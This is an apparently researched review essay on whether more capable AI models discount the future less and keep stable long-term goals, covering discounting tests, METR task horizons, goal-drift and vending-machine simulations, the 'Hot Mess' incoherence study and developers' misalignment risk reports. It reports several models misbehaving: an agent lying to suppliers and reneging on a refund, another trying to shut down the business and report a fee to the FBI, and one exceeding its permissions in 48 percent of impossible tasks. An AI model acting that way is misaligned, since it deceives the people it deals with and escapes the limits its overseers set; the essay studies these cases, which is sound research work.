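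Fish and colleagues also told 15 of the models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular annual rate, between 1 and 20 percent. The offers were close to the point where the right answer changes, and the models chose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time. One sentence in the prompt can therefore make a model act patiently or impatiently without changing its capability. The rates in the table describe what each model does by default.

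### Do larger models discount more like people?

*Utility Engineering*, a study from the Center for AI Safety, looked at the shape of the discount curve as well as its steepness. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated how much later money the model treated as equal to $1,000 now, then tested whether an exponential or a hyperbolic curve fitted these estimates better. As models' scores on a broad test of knowledge rose, hyperbolic curves fitted more closely and exponential curves less closely.

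This trend suggests that larger models' choices are less consistent over time, because hyperbolic discounters can reverse their preferences. If larger models really discount more hyperbolically, they are more likely to abandon a patient plan when the earlier reward is close. But the researchers did not test for such reversals.

The researchers instead call the result "highly significant" because hyperbolic discounting puts more weight on distant outcomes, which they take to mean that these models care considerably about the future. But the shape of a discount curve does not show how much weight the future gets. For example, a reward five years away keeps 2.7 percent of its value for a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.02 per day, and 78 percent for an exponential discounter with a rate of 5 percent a year. The hyperbolic discounter gives a reward more weight than the exponential one does only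 if the reward is more than about 140 years away, and the longest delay in the study was five years.

The study also left out models whose choices did not form a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the models that remained. Its newest models date from 2024. GPT-4o, whose choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, also appears in *EconEvals*, where its implied discount rate shows the same pattern of diminishing impatience, falling from 12.7 percent at one month to 6.0 percent at five years. But GPT-5's rate stays between 4.7 and 5.4 percent at all four delays, which is close to exponential discounting, and Claude 4.5 Opus's rate is almost as steady, at 5.1 to 5.8 percent.

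Gemini 3 Pro is the main exception, but a simple habit could explain most of its curve. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may charge something for the trouble of waiting at all. Suppose a model discounts by 9 percent a year and also subtracts a flat $1.34 from any later payment:

| Delay | Rate that this rule would imply | Gemini 3 Pro's measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 24.8% | 24.8% |
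| Six months | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| One year | 10.2% | 12.0% |
| Five years | 9.2% | 9.0% |

A flat charge matters most at short delays because little interest has built up by then. Over one month, an annual rate of 24.8 percent means asking for only about $102.09 instead of $100, although the rate may sound very impatient.

Models' answers to other questions about preferences also became more human-like as the models got larger, at least for a time. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models 16 questions from psychology experiments, repeating each question 100 times. On the six questions about preferences, larger and newer models more often made the same irrational choices as most people. Claude 2 mostly made the human-like choice on one question, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. On the ten questions about beliefs,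 such as how to estimate a probability, larger and newer models instead gave the correct answer more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly answered two of them correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

If choices about time followed the same pattern as other preferences, more capable models would come to discount the future as steeply as people do, though they would also forecast it better. Bini and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences are human-like partly because they were trained on human feedback. However, at least four of the six preference questions concern risk or gambles rather than time, and the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

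Later models that reason at length before answering seem less human-like in how they choose between gambles. According to *Sparks of Rationality*, they tend to choose whichever gamble pays more on average, and show little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. They also follow the basic rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, more closely. But the study found little consistent pattern in most models' choices between sooner and later rewards, so better reasoning about gambles has not clearly carried over to these choices.

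### Why can the same model look both patient and impatient?

Some models seem very patient on a questionnaire designed for people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard set of 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. The models' discount rates ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0041 per day, three to eight times lower than the 0.013 of a human control group. A reward loses half its value in 77 days at the human rate and in 625 days at the lowest model rate.

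The Claude and Gemini models in this test both had a k of 0.0016. A chooser with that k would want at least $158 in a year to give up $100 today. In *EconEvals*, Claude and Gemini models would accept $105 to $112. The two tests used different sums, delays and wording, and perhaps different versions of the models, so it is hard to know which result to trust.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tried a more demanding method on two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. For each of the 27 questions, they kept the immediate sum fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model changed its answer. They did this with and without asking the model to explain its reasoning first.

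| Model | k from the questionnaire | Questions with a switching point | Average k at those points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | not reported | 10 of 27 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | not reported | 12 of 27 | 0.086 |

By this method, the average discount rate was 30 times higher than on the questionnaire for Qwen3-4B and about 50 times higher for Qwen3-8B. A few extreme values raise these averages, but even the median for Qwen3-4B was seven times its questionnaire figure. Both models' switching points also varied greatly from question to question. A person with a settled discount rate would give similar results under both methods.

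Qwen3-4B chose to wait less often when it had room to reason, which is the opposite of what should happen if planning capacity makes a chooser patient. With reasoning, it often took the immediate sum however large the later one became. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that the $31 gave "immediate access to the money". When the later sum was $85, it had also mentioned possible inflation, which could hardly matter over seven days. Qwen3-8B weighed the options more carefully and had more switching points when it reasoned, but its average discount rate, k, hardly changed.

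The reasoning did not always determine the answer either. Qwen3-4B once wrote that it would prefer $14 today, but then chose $280 in 19 days. In another case, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days. When the later sum rose to $925, it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now but chose to wait.

These were short explanations from small models, so they do not rule out an effect of longer reasoning in stronger ones. In a rough comparison from *EconEvals*, Gemini 3 Pro was impatient despite using a high level of reasoning, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, was one of the most patient. Reasoning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for patient choices.

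### Choosing money that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models understand how a delay affects a goal. They gave 30 models 960 versions of a choice between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most versions included a deadline. If the deadline is two years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so a sensible chooser takes it, however patient they are.

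This table lists how often four of the models chose the ten-year option. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage.

| Deadline | Can the ten-year payment arrive in time? | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 1 year | no | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
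| 2 years | no | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | no | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | yes | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

With a deadline of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the undeliverable payment 47 to 53 percent of the time. The model was mostly picking whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same payment in at most 6 percent of cases. The original Qwen3-4B chose the undeliverable payment even more often with deadlines of two and five years.

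Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time. On this test, the more capable models are clearly more coherent, meaning that their choices serve the stated goal. The result also casts doubt on the small models' apparent patience. Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment 99 percent of the time when there was no deadline, but also 82 percent of the time when the money would arrive eight years too late, so it may just be picking the larger number.

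With no deadline, the more capable models were slightly less willing to wait. When the later payment was $100,000, GPT-5.4 chose it 62.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 81 percent, compared with 97 percent for Qwen3-4B. All three always waited for $300,000. Waiting for $100,000 in ten years instead of taking $20,000 in six months earns about 18.5 percent a year. GPT-5's implied discount rate in *EconEvals* was 4.9 percent, and a chooser with that rate would always wait, so GPT-5.4 was much less patient here than its predecessor was in that study.

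Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed by following a crude rule of taking the early money whenever the deadline is less than ten years away. They point out that the models switch from almost never waiting to almost always waiting when the deadline reaches ten years. But a model that reasoned perfectly would switch at the same point, because that is when the later payment arrives. At deadlines of 20 to 50 years, the order of the options does start to affect the choices of some smaller Claude models, which suggests that their understanding is shallow, but it does not affect those of Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers could distinguish the rule from real reasoning by moving the later payment to three years and checking whether the switch moves too.

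### Can developers change patience without changing capability?

If patience came with capability, it would be hard to change one without the other. The models that followed any interest rate on request are evidence that a prompt can change patience without changing capability. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change patience by intervening on models' internal workings.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes short-term from long-term text. They added this pattern to the numbers in one layer while Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was running, a technique called steering. With the best settings, the odds that the model would favour a long-term sentence over a short-term one rose by a factor of 3.4. In longer answers, the model moved from dealing with urgent problems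 to discussing strategy. Subtracting the pattern had the opposite effect in both cases.

Very strong steering made the model's writing worse, which limited how strongly the researchers could steer it. They also measured which sentences the model favoured, which may not predict how it would choose between payments. The experiment is therefore only suggestive, but it fits the view that a model's time horizon is partly separate from its skill.

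### Preferences, textbook economics or role-play?

All these tests assume that a model's answer shows how much the model itself values later rewards. But the model may, for example, be repeating what it has learned about economics or predicting what a certain kind of person would choose.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes an exchange with a model that had made a series of choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sooner payment, which fell from 20 cents to 13. Asked how it had chosen, the model replied that it had no use for money. It said it had recognised "a classic experiment in economics and psychology", recalled that people discount hyperbolically, and estimated when a typical person would switch to the later payment. A model's account of its own answers can be inaccurate, as Qwen3-4B's contradictory reasoning illustrates, but this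 explanation is plausible because writing about these experiments is common in the text that models learn from.

Answers that fit the hyperbolic formula are especially hard to interpret, because a larger model may fit it better as a result of knowing the research better. Its curve would then be evidence of what it has read about people.

Role-play can have a large effect too. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the Qwen models to answer as a person dependent on heroin, the models' questionnaire discount rates rose by a factor of about 1.6, similar to the roughly twofold difference between real heroin patients and the control group. But when Qwen3-8B explained its reasoning in this role, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, often because waiting might help with recovery. In one case it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once. It seems to have been writing about a patient trying to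 practise self-control.

The results in *EconEvals* are more stable. Fish and colleagues repeated one part of their test with 36 different names for the user. Differences between the six models accounted for 98 percent of the variation in implied rates, and the name had no significant overall effect. However, Gemini 3 Pro chose somewhat differently for male and female names, in the same direction as the difference between men and women in Falk and colleagues' global survey. This suggests that it was partly predicting what the user would want. A model could also answer consistently because it gives every user the same advice, so consistency does not establish that it has a preference of its own.

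Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's choice depends on the order of the options. *Utility Engineering* treats this as a way of expressing indifference. A person who must choose between two equally good options might always pick the first, and a model may do the same. As evidence, the paper reports that counting such cases as ties improved predictions of models' other choices.

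This explanation does not work for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in the deadline test. Someone indifferent between $20,000 and a later $100,000 should prefer a later $500,000. But the model's bias towards the first option was about as strong for all three sums, so it was apparently not comparing the options.

### What would a better test need?

Money is a poor reward for testing a language model, because an imaginary $80 can't buy it anything. A better test would use outcomes the system already works towards, such as points in a game or success on a task. For example, an agent running a simulated shop could spend its budget on stock that sells today or on a machine that raises output next month. Researchers could compare what the agent does for its own score with what it recommends to a customer and what it predicts a typical person would do. If all three are the same, the test may be measuring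 general knowledge about choices rather than the agent's own patience.

The test also has to separate time preference from other reasons for refusing to wait. *Why wait?* (2026) lists several that researchers often see as discounting, including uncertainty combined with dislike of risk, and diminishing returns. Diminishing returns alone can have a large effect. Suppose someone values a reward a year away 5 percent less than the same reward today, but gets only twice as much benefit from four times as much money (so the benefit grows with the square root of the sum). This person needs about $110.80 in a year to give up $100 now, and a researcher who ignored diminishing returns would report an interest rate of about 11 percent. A 2 percent chance that the payment never arrives would raise that rate further.

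Researchers should vary the order and wording of the options, and include some questions with a clearly right answer, such as $54 now or $54 later. They should also both ask fixed questions and search for the switching point, since the two methods gave such different results for the Qwen models. To measure time consistency, they would have to offer an agent the same choice again when the earlier reward was close.

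If the correlation between capability and patience were 0.23 among models, as it is among people, researchers would need about 146 independent models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. *EconEvals* had 16, and models from one developer are not really independent, because they share data and training methods. Developers could get a clearer answer by training a series of models the same way and varying only the computing power. They would also need to repeat the tests as models improve. The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and developers have since released more capable ones.

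Finally, a patience score should predict how a system behaves in other settings. Fish and colleagues found some evidence of this kind for another of their tests, in which models divided work between employees. Models that favoured equal pay over company revenue tended to come from developers whose models people rated as more left-leaning. There is no similar evidence yet that a model with a low implied interest rate will invest more for the future, or keep working towards a distant goal, when it acts as an agent.

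## Do capable AI agents keep to a goal over long stretches of work?

A model needs only a few seconds to choose between $50 now and $80 later, so its choice does not show whether it would keep working towards a distant reward through hours of setbacks. Agents offer a better test because they may take hundreds of steps to finish one job. The best of them now complete work that would take a person days. But there is far more evidence that agents can stick to a job someone else has set than that they have long-horizon goals.

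### How long a task can agents finish?

The best-known estimates come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its version of the task horizon, the 50 percent horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

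P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and h is 40 hours, the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a 40-hour task, an 80 percent chance on a ten-hour task and a 99 percent chance on a 24-minute task. It would fail one in six eight-hour tasks.

In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for a model released only weeks into the year, her forecast already seemed much too conservative to her (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026). *AI Can Now Finish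 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year.

| Model | Date of estimate | Length of task, in human time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
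| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The longer estimates are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how much time a person would need for them. METR warned that its older tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are also estimates.

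The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ in speed, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon reported as 40 hours could then really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

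Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

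METR's typical long task resembles repairing a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each. An agent that forgot what it was doing would fail at the repair task, even though it usually has to keep going for only a fraction of the time a person would need.

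### Do the results carry over to ordinary work?

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike most jobs. OpenAI has looked at work that its own researchers give to agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March its agents completed, without help, 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 46 percent. Results depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing code for running models.

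Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that METR's chart gives a misleading impression of real work. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam puts the horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolating from METR's results for models of the same general capability gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times longer.

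Part of this large gap may arise because employees give agents jobs that depend on earlier conversations or unwritten knowledge, and they may use simple scripts for the easiest work. METR also found in its own studies that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program tested it. Naam's comparison therefore casts doubt on forecasts that treat METR's horizon as the length of any job an agent can do, but not on the finding that agents can stay on course through long, well-specified jobs.

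AI agents are also weak at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff to use, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated models' designs clearly below it. Pursuing a goal for years requires this kind of judgement, since nobody will supply a program that checks each month's progress.

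### What does finishing a task show?

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99.3 percent of the time will finish about half of its attempts. If its error rate falls from 0.7 percent to 0.07 percent, it will finish about half of its attempts at jobs of 1,000 steps. It can do these longer jobs because it makes fewer mistakes, and its goals need not extend any further into the future than before. Real agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which lets them finish still longer jobs without any change in their goals.

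An agent's goal in a long task comes from its instructions. A company might ask an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, which takes thousands of steps, and then ask another copy of the agent to move them back. If the copy works just as hard to reverse the move, the agent was following instructions in both jobs, and neither is evidence that it prefers one database to the other.

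If the agent instead had its own aim of promoting the new database, it might keep making small changes to that end after the job was over, or do the second job worse than the first. It might return to the subject unprompted in unrelated work, and accept a lower score to do so. One such incident could be an accident, but the same bias across many jobs, with different instructions and users, would be good evidence of a long-term goal.

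Task horizons still matter for safety, because a system would need the same skills to achieve a harmful long-term goal. A model that loses track of its task after an hour can't carry out a month-long plan, whatever its goals are. Longer horizons remove that obstacle, though they don't make a harmful goal more likely.

### Do agents drift from the goal they were given?

An agent may fail because it lacks a skill or because it drifts into doing something other than its task, and success rates don't show which. Rauno Arike and colleagues tested for drift in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They put models in charge of simulated stock trading, gave each a goal in its opening instructions, and then pressured it to pursue a competing goal. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for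 more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. But every model they tested drifted to some degree.

Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text. As the record of an agent's work gets longer, it contains more examples of the agent's past actions, and the opening instruction makes up a smaller share of what the agent reads. The agent may then repeat those actions instead of returning to the task it was given.

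*Inherited Goal Drift*, a 2026 follow-up by Achyutha Menon and colleagues, found that newer models were better at keeping to their goal in the same trading simulation, and mostly did so even under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A person who takes over a colleague's badly managed portfolio may also continue the colleague's mistakes for a while. Still, an agent that abandons its goal because of the record it inherits does not seem to have a firm goal independent of that record.

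Running a business requires an agent to persist for much longer. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the earnings. Each of these jobs is simple, but a full run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

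Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some forgot orders or assumed goods had arrived when they hadn't, then fell into long digressions and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns did not tend to happen when the model's working memory filled up, so a lack of memory probably doesn't explain them.

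Newer models do better on a revised version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which also starts with $500 and lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,478 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,018 in early 2026. The rules differ, so these sums can't be compared with those from the first version, but they show that agents could by then keep a business going for a simulated year.

Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs found that it lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and that it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. The model pursued its goal single-mindedly over hundreds of simulated days and caused harm within the simulation, but the goal came from its instructions. To find out whether it had any interest of its own in money, the researchers would have to run the same business with a different instruction,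 such as to keep customers happy and break even, and see whether it still tried to get rich.

### Are smarter systems less coherent?

The improvement in these tests suggests that more capable agents are more coherent, in the sense that they stick better to one assigned aim. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who doubted in 2023 that smarter systems would be more coherent, tested the idea with a small survey. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, well-known humans, other organisms, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five others ranked them all by intelligence, and a different six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals could explain their behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

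Within each category, the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group considered less coherent. If this is right about people, it also undermines the second step of the argument from human patience, which treats patience as a sign of consistent aims that come with greater ability.

The survey is far too small to settle the question. The participants were scientists whom Sohl-Dickstein knew, mostly from machine learning and neuroscience. They agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood "coherence" differently. He also points out that a clever creature's actions may look incoherent only because we can't follow its reasons. For example, a crow does many more things than a sea anemone, and an observer will understand a smaller share of them.

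Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study on which Sohl-Dickstein also worked, measured the behaviour of AI models directly. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the amount by which its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The share of error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence:

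Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For example, each programming task has a set of automatic tests, and the error on a test is 1 if the agent's program fails it and 0 if it passes. If the program passes a test with probability p, the average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the average error gives p.

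| Chance of passing the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, then, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that gets better at the test becomes more incoherent by this measure. With many tests the relation is looser, because an agent may always pass some and always fail others. But a rise in error-incoherence can still mean that the agent has stopped making consistent mistakes and now makes only occasional ones.

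### What happens with longer reasoning and larger models?

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 real programming problems, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being switched off.

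Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length for that question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. This is the study's strongest result, since neither the difficulty of the question nor a change in accuracy can easily explain it. It still doesn't establish that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when it is confused. When the researchers instead gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, most of them became slightly less incoherent.

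The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions, but its share stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The largest model had about 5 million parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the smallest. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably.

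Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will more often cause something like an industrial accident than pursue a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They expect such accidents partly because small errors add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

Correction can work very well where it is possible. Averaging several answers to the same question does not change the bias but divides the variance by the number of answers. If bias and variance each make up half of the error, averaging 32 answers reduces error-incoherence from 50 percent to 3 percent. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average 32 versions of that action, but it can draft an email 32 times before sending one. The problem is therefore worst where the agent can't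 plan before it acts.

### Does inconsistency rule out a dangerous goal?

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon after the study, argues that the share of error due to variance has little to do with whether a system pursues a goal. A model whose errors were tiny but almost all random would score as highly incoherent, even if it nearly always achieved its goal. A rock would score as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time, as would a broken program that gives the same answer to every question.

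The critique also disputes the emphasis on cases where larger models were more incoherent. In most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed about the same or fell as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell for four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly only for the hardest. The small models trained to imitate an optimiser are also weak evidence, because their consistent errors come from a lack of skill rather than from pursuing a different goal.

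Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems which optimise a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of their kind, so we should not expect to get one without considerable effort. According to the critique, the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and developers have built those. Training does not pick systems at random. Companies are putting considerable effort into agents that solve hard problems over long periods, and they have commercial reasons to continue.

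One of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism. The researcher said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that the team had studied whether errors were consistent between separate attempts, not whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence.

Judging whether an agent has long-horizon goals requires distinguishing its consistency within a single attempt from its consistency across attempts. Suppose a city asks an agent to reduce traffic and runs it twice in simulation. In one run, the agent chooses trams and spends a year building them, overruling every objection. In the other, it chooses toll roads and is just as stubborn. The plans differ greatly between runs, but the agent keeps to one plan throughout each run. The goal-drift and vending-machine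 tests measure consistency within a run, and newer models have improved on both.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Agents now fail less often at tasks of a given length, and a large share of their remaining failures on long tasks may be erratic. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, when the longest horizons were a few hours, so their figures may not apply to agents that can do a week's work.

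An incoherent system can also do serious damage. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. By that rule, a system with a capability of 10 that wastes half of it has an effectiveness of 5, while one with a capability of 2 that wastes a tenth has an effectiveness of 1.8. A commenter on the critique gives the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, but far more powerful. The commenter also gives the example of people living next to an anthill, who may have a jumble of changing projects but could still destroy the anthill for the sake of any one of them.

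These replies weaken the conclusion that incoherence makes AI safe. They do not show that capability leads to stable long-term goals, because a powerful system with many short-lived projects would be dangerous without having such a goal. Hägele and colleagues consider consistent failure likely in one case, when developers train a system on an objective that differs from what they intended. Greater capability will then reduce the system's other errors and make it pursue the wrong objective more reliably, though the error itself would come from the training objective.

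### Do current models have stable aims of their own?

None of the experiments so far was designed to detect hidden objectives in a model. Hägele and colleagues needed questions with a known right answer to measure bias, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about such objectives. The closest evidence is in developers' own safety assessments.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 percent of cases, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in none. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models must pursue their tasks more ruthlessly. But a model that exceeds its permissions to finish a task is still pursuing that task, so the test provides little evidence about hidden aims. If the test had 300 attempts,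 for instance, a result of zero would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent.

Anthropic has addressed more directly whether its models have stable goals. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage, it was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 did not have consistent, coherent dangerous goals. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it called the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible. In a later assessment, it judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

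METR reviewed that later assessment in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

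A model that could not carry out a harmful plan would be low-risk whether or not it had a stable aim. METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk is low is therefore only weak evidence that current models lack a stable aim, and no evidence that they have one. If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, their assessment will become less reassuring as task horizons grow, unless researchers get better at finding out what a model is aiming for.
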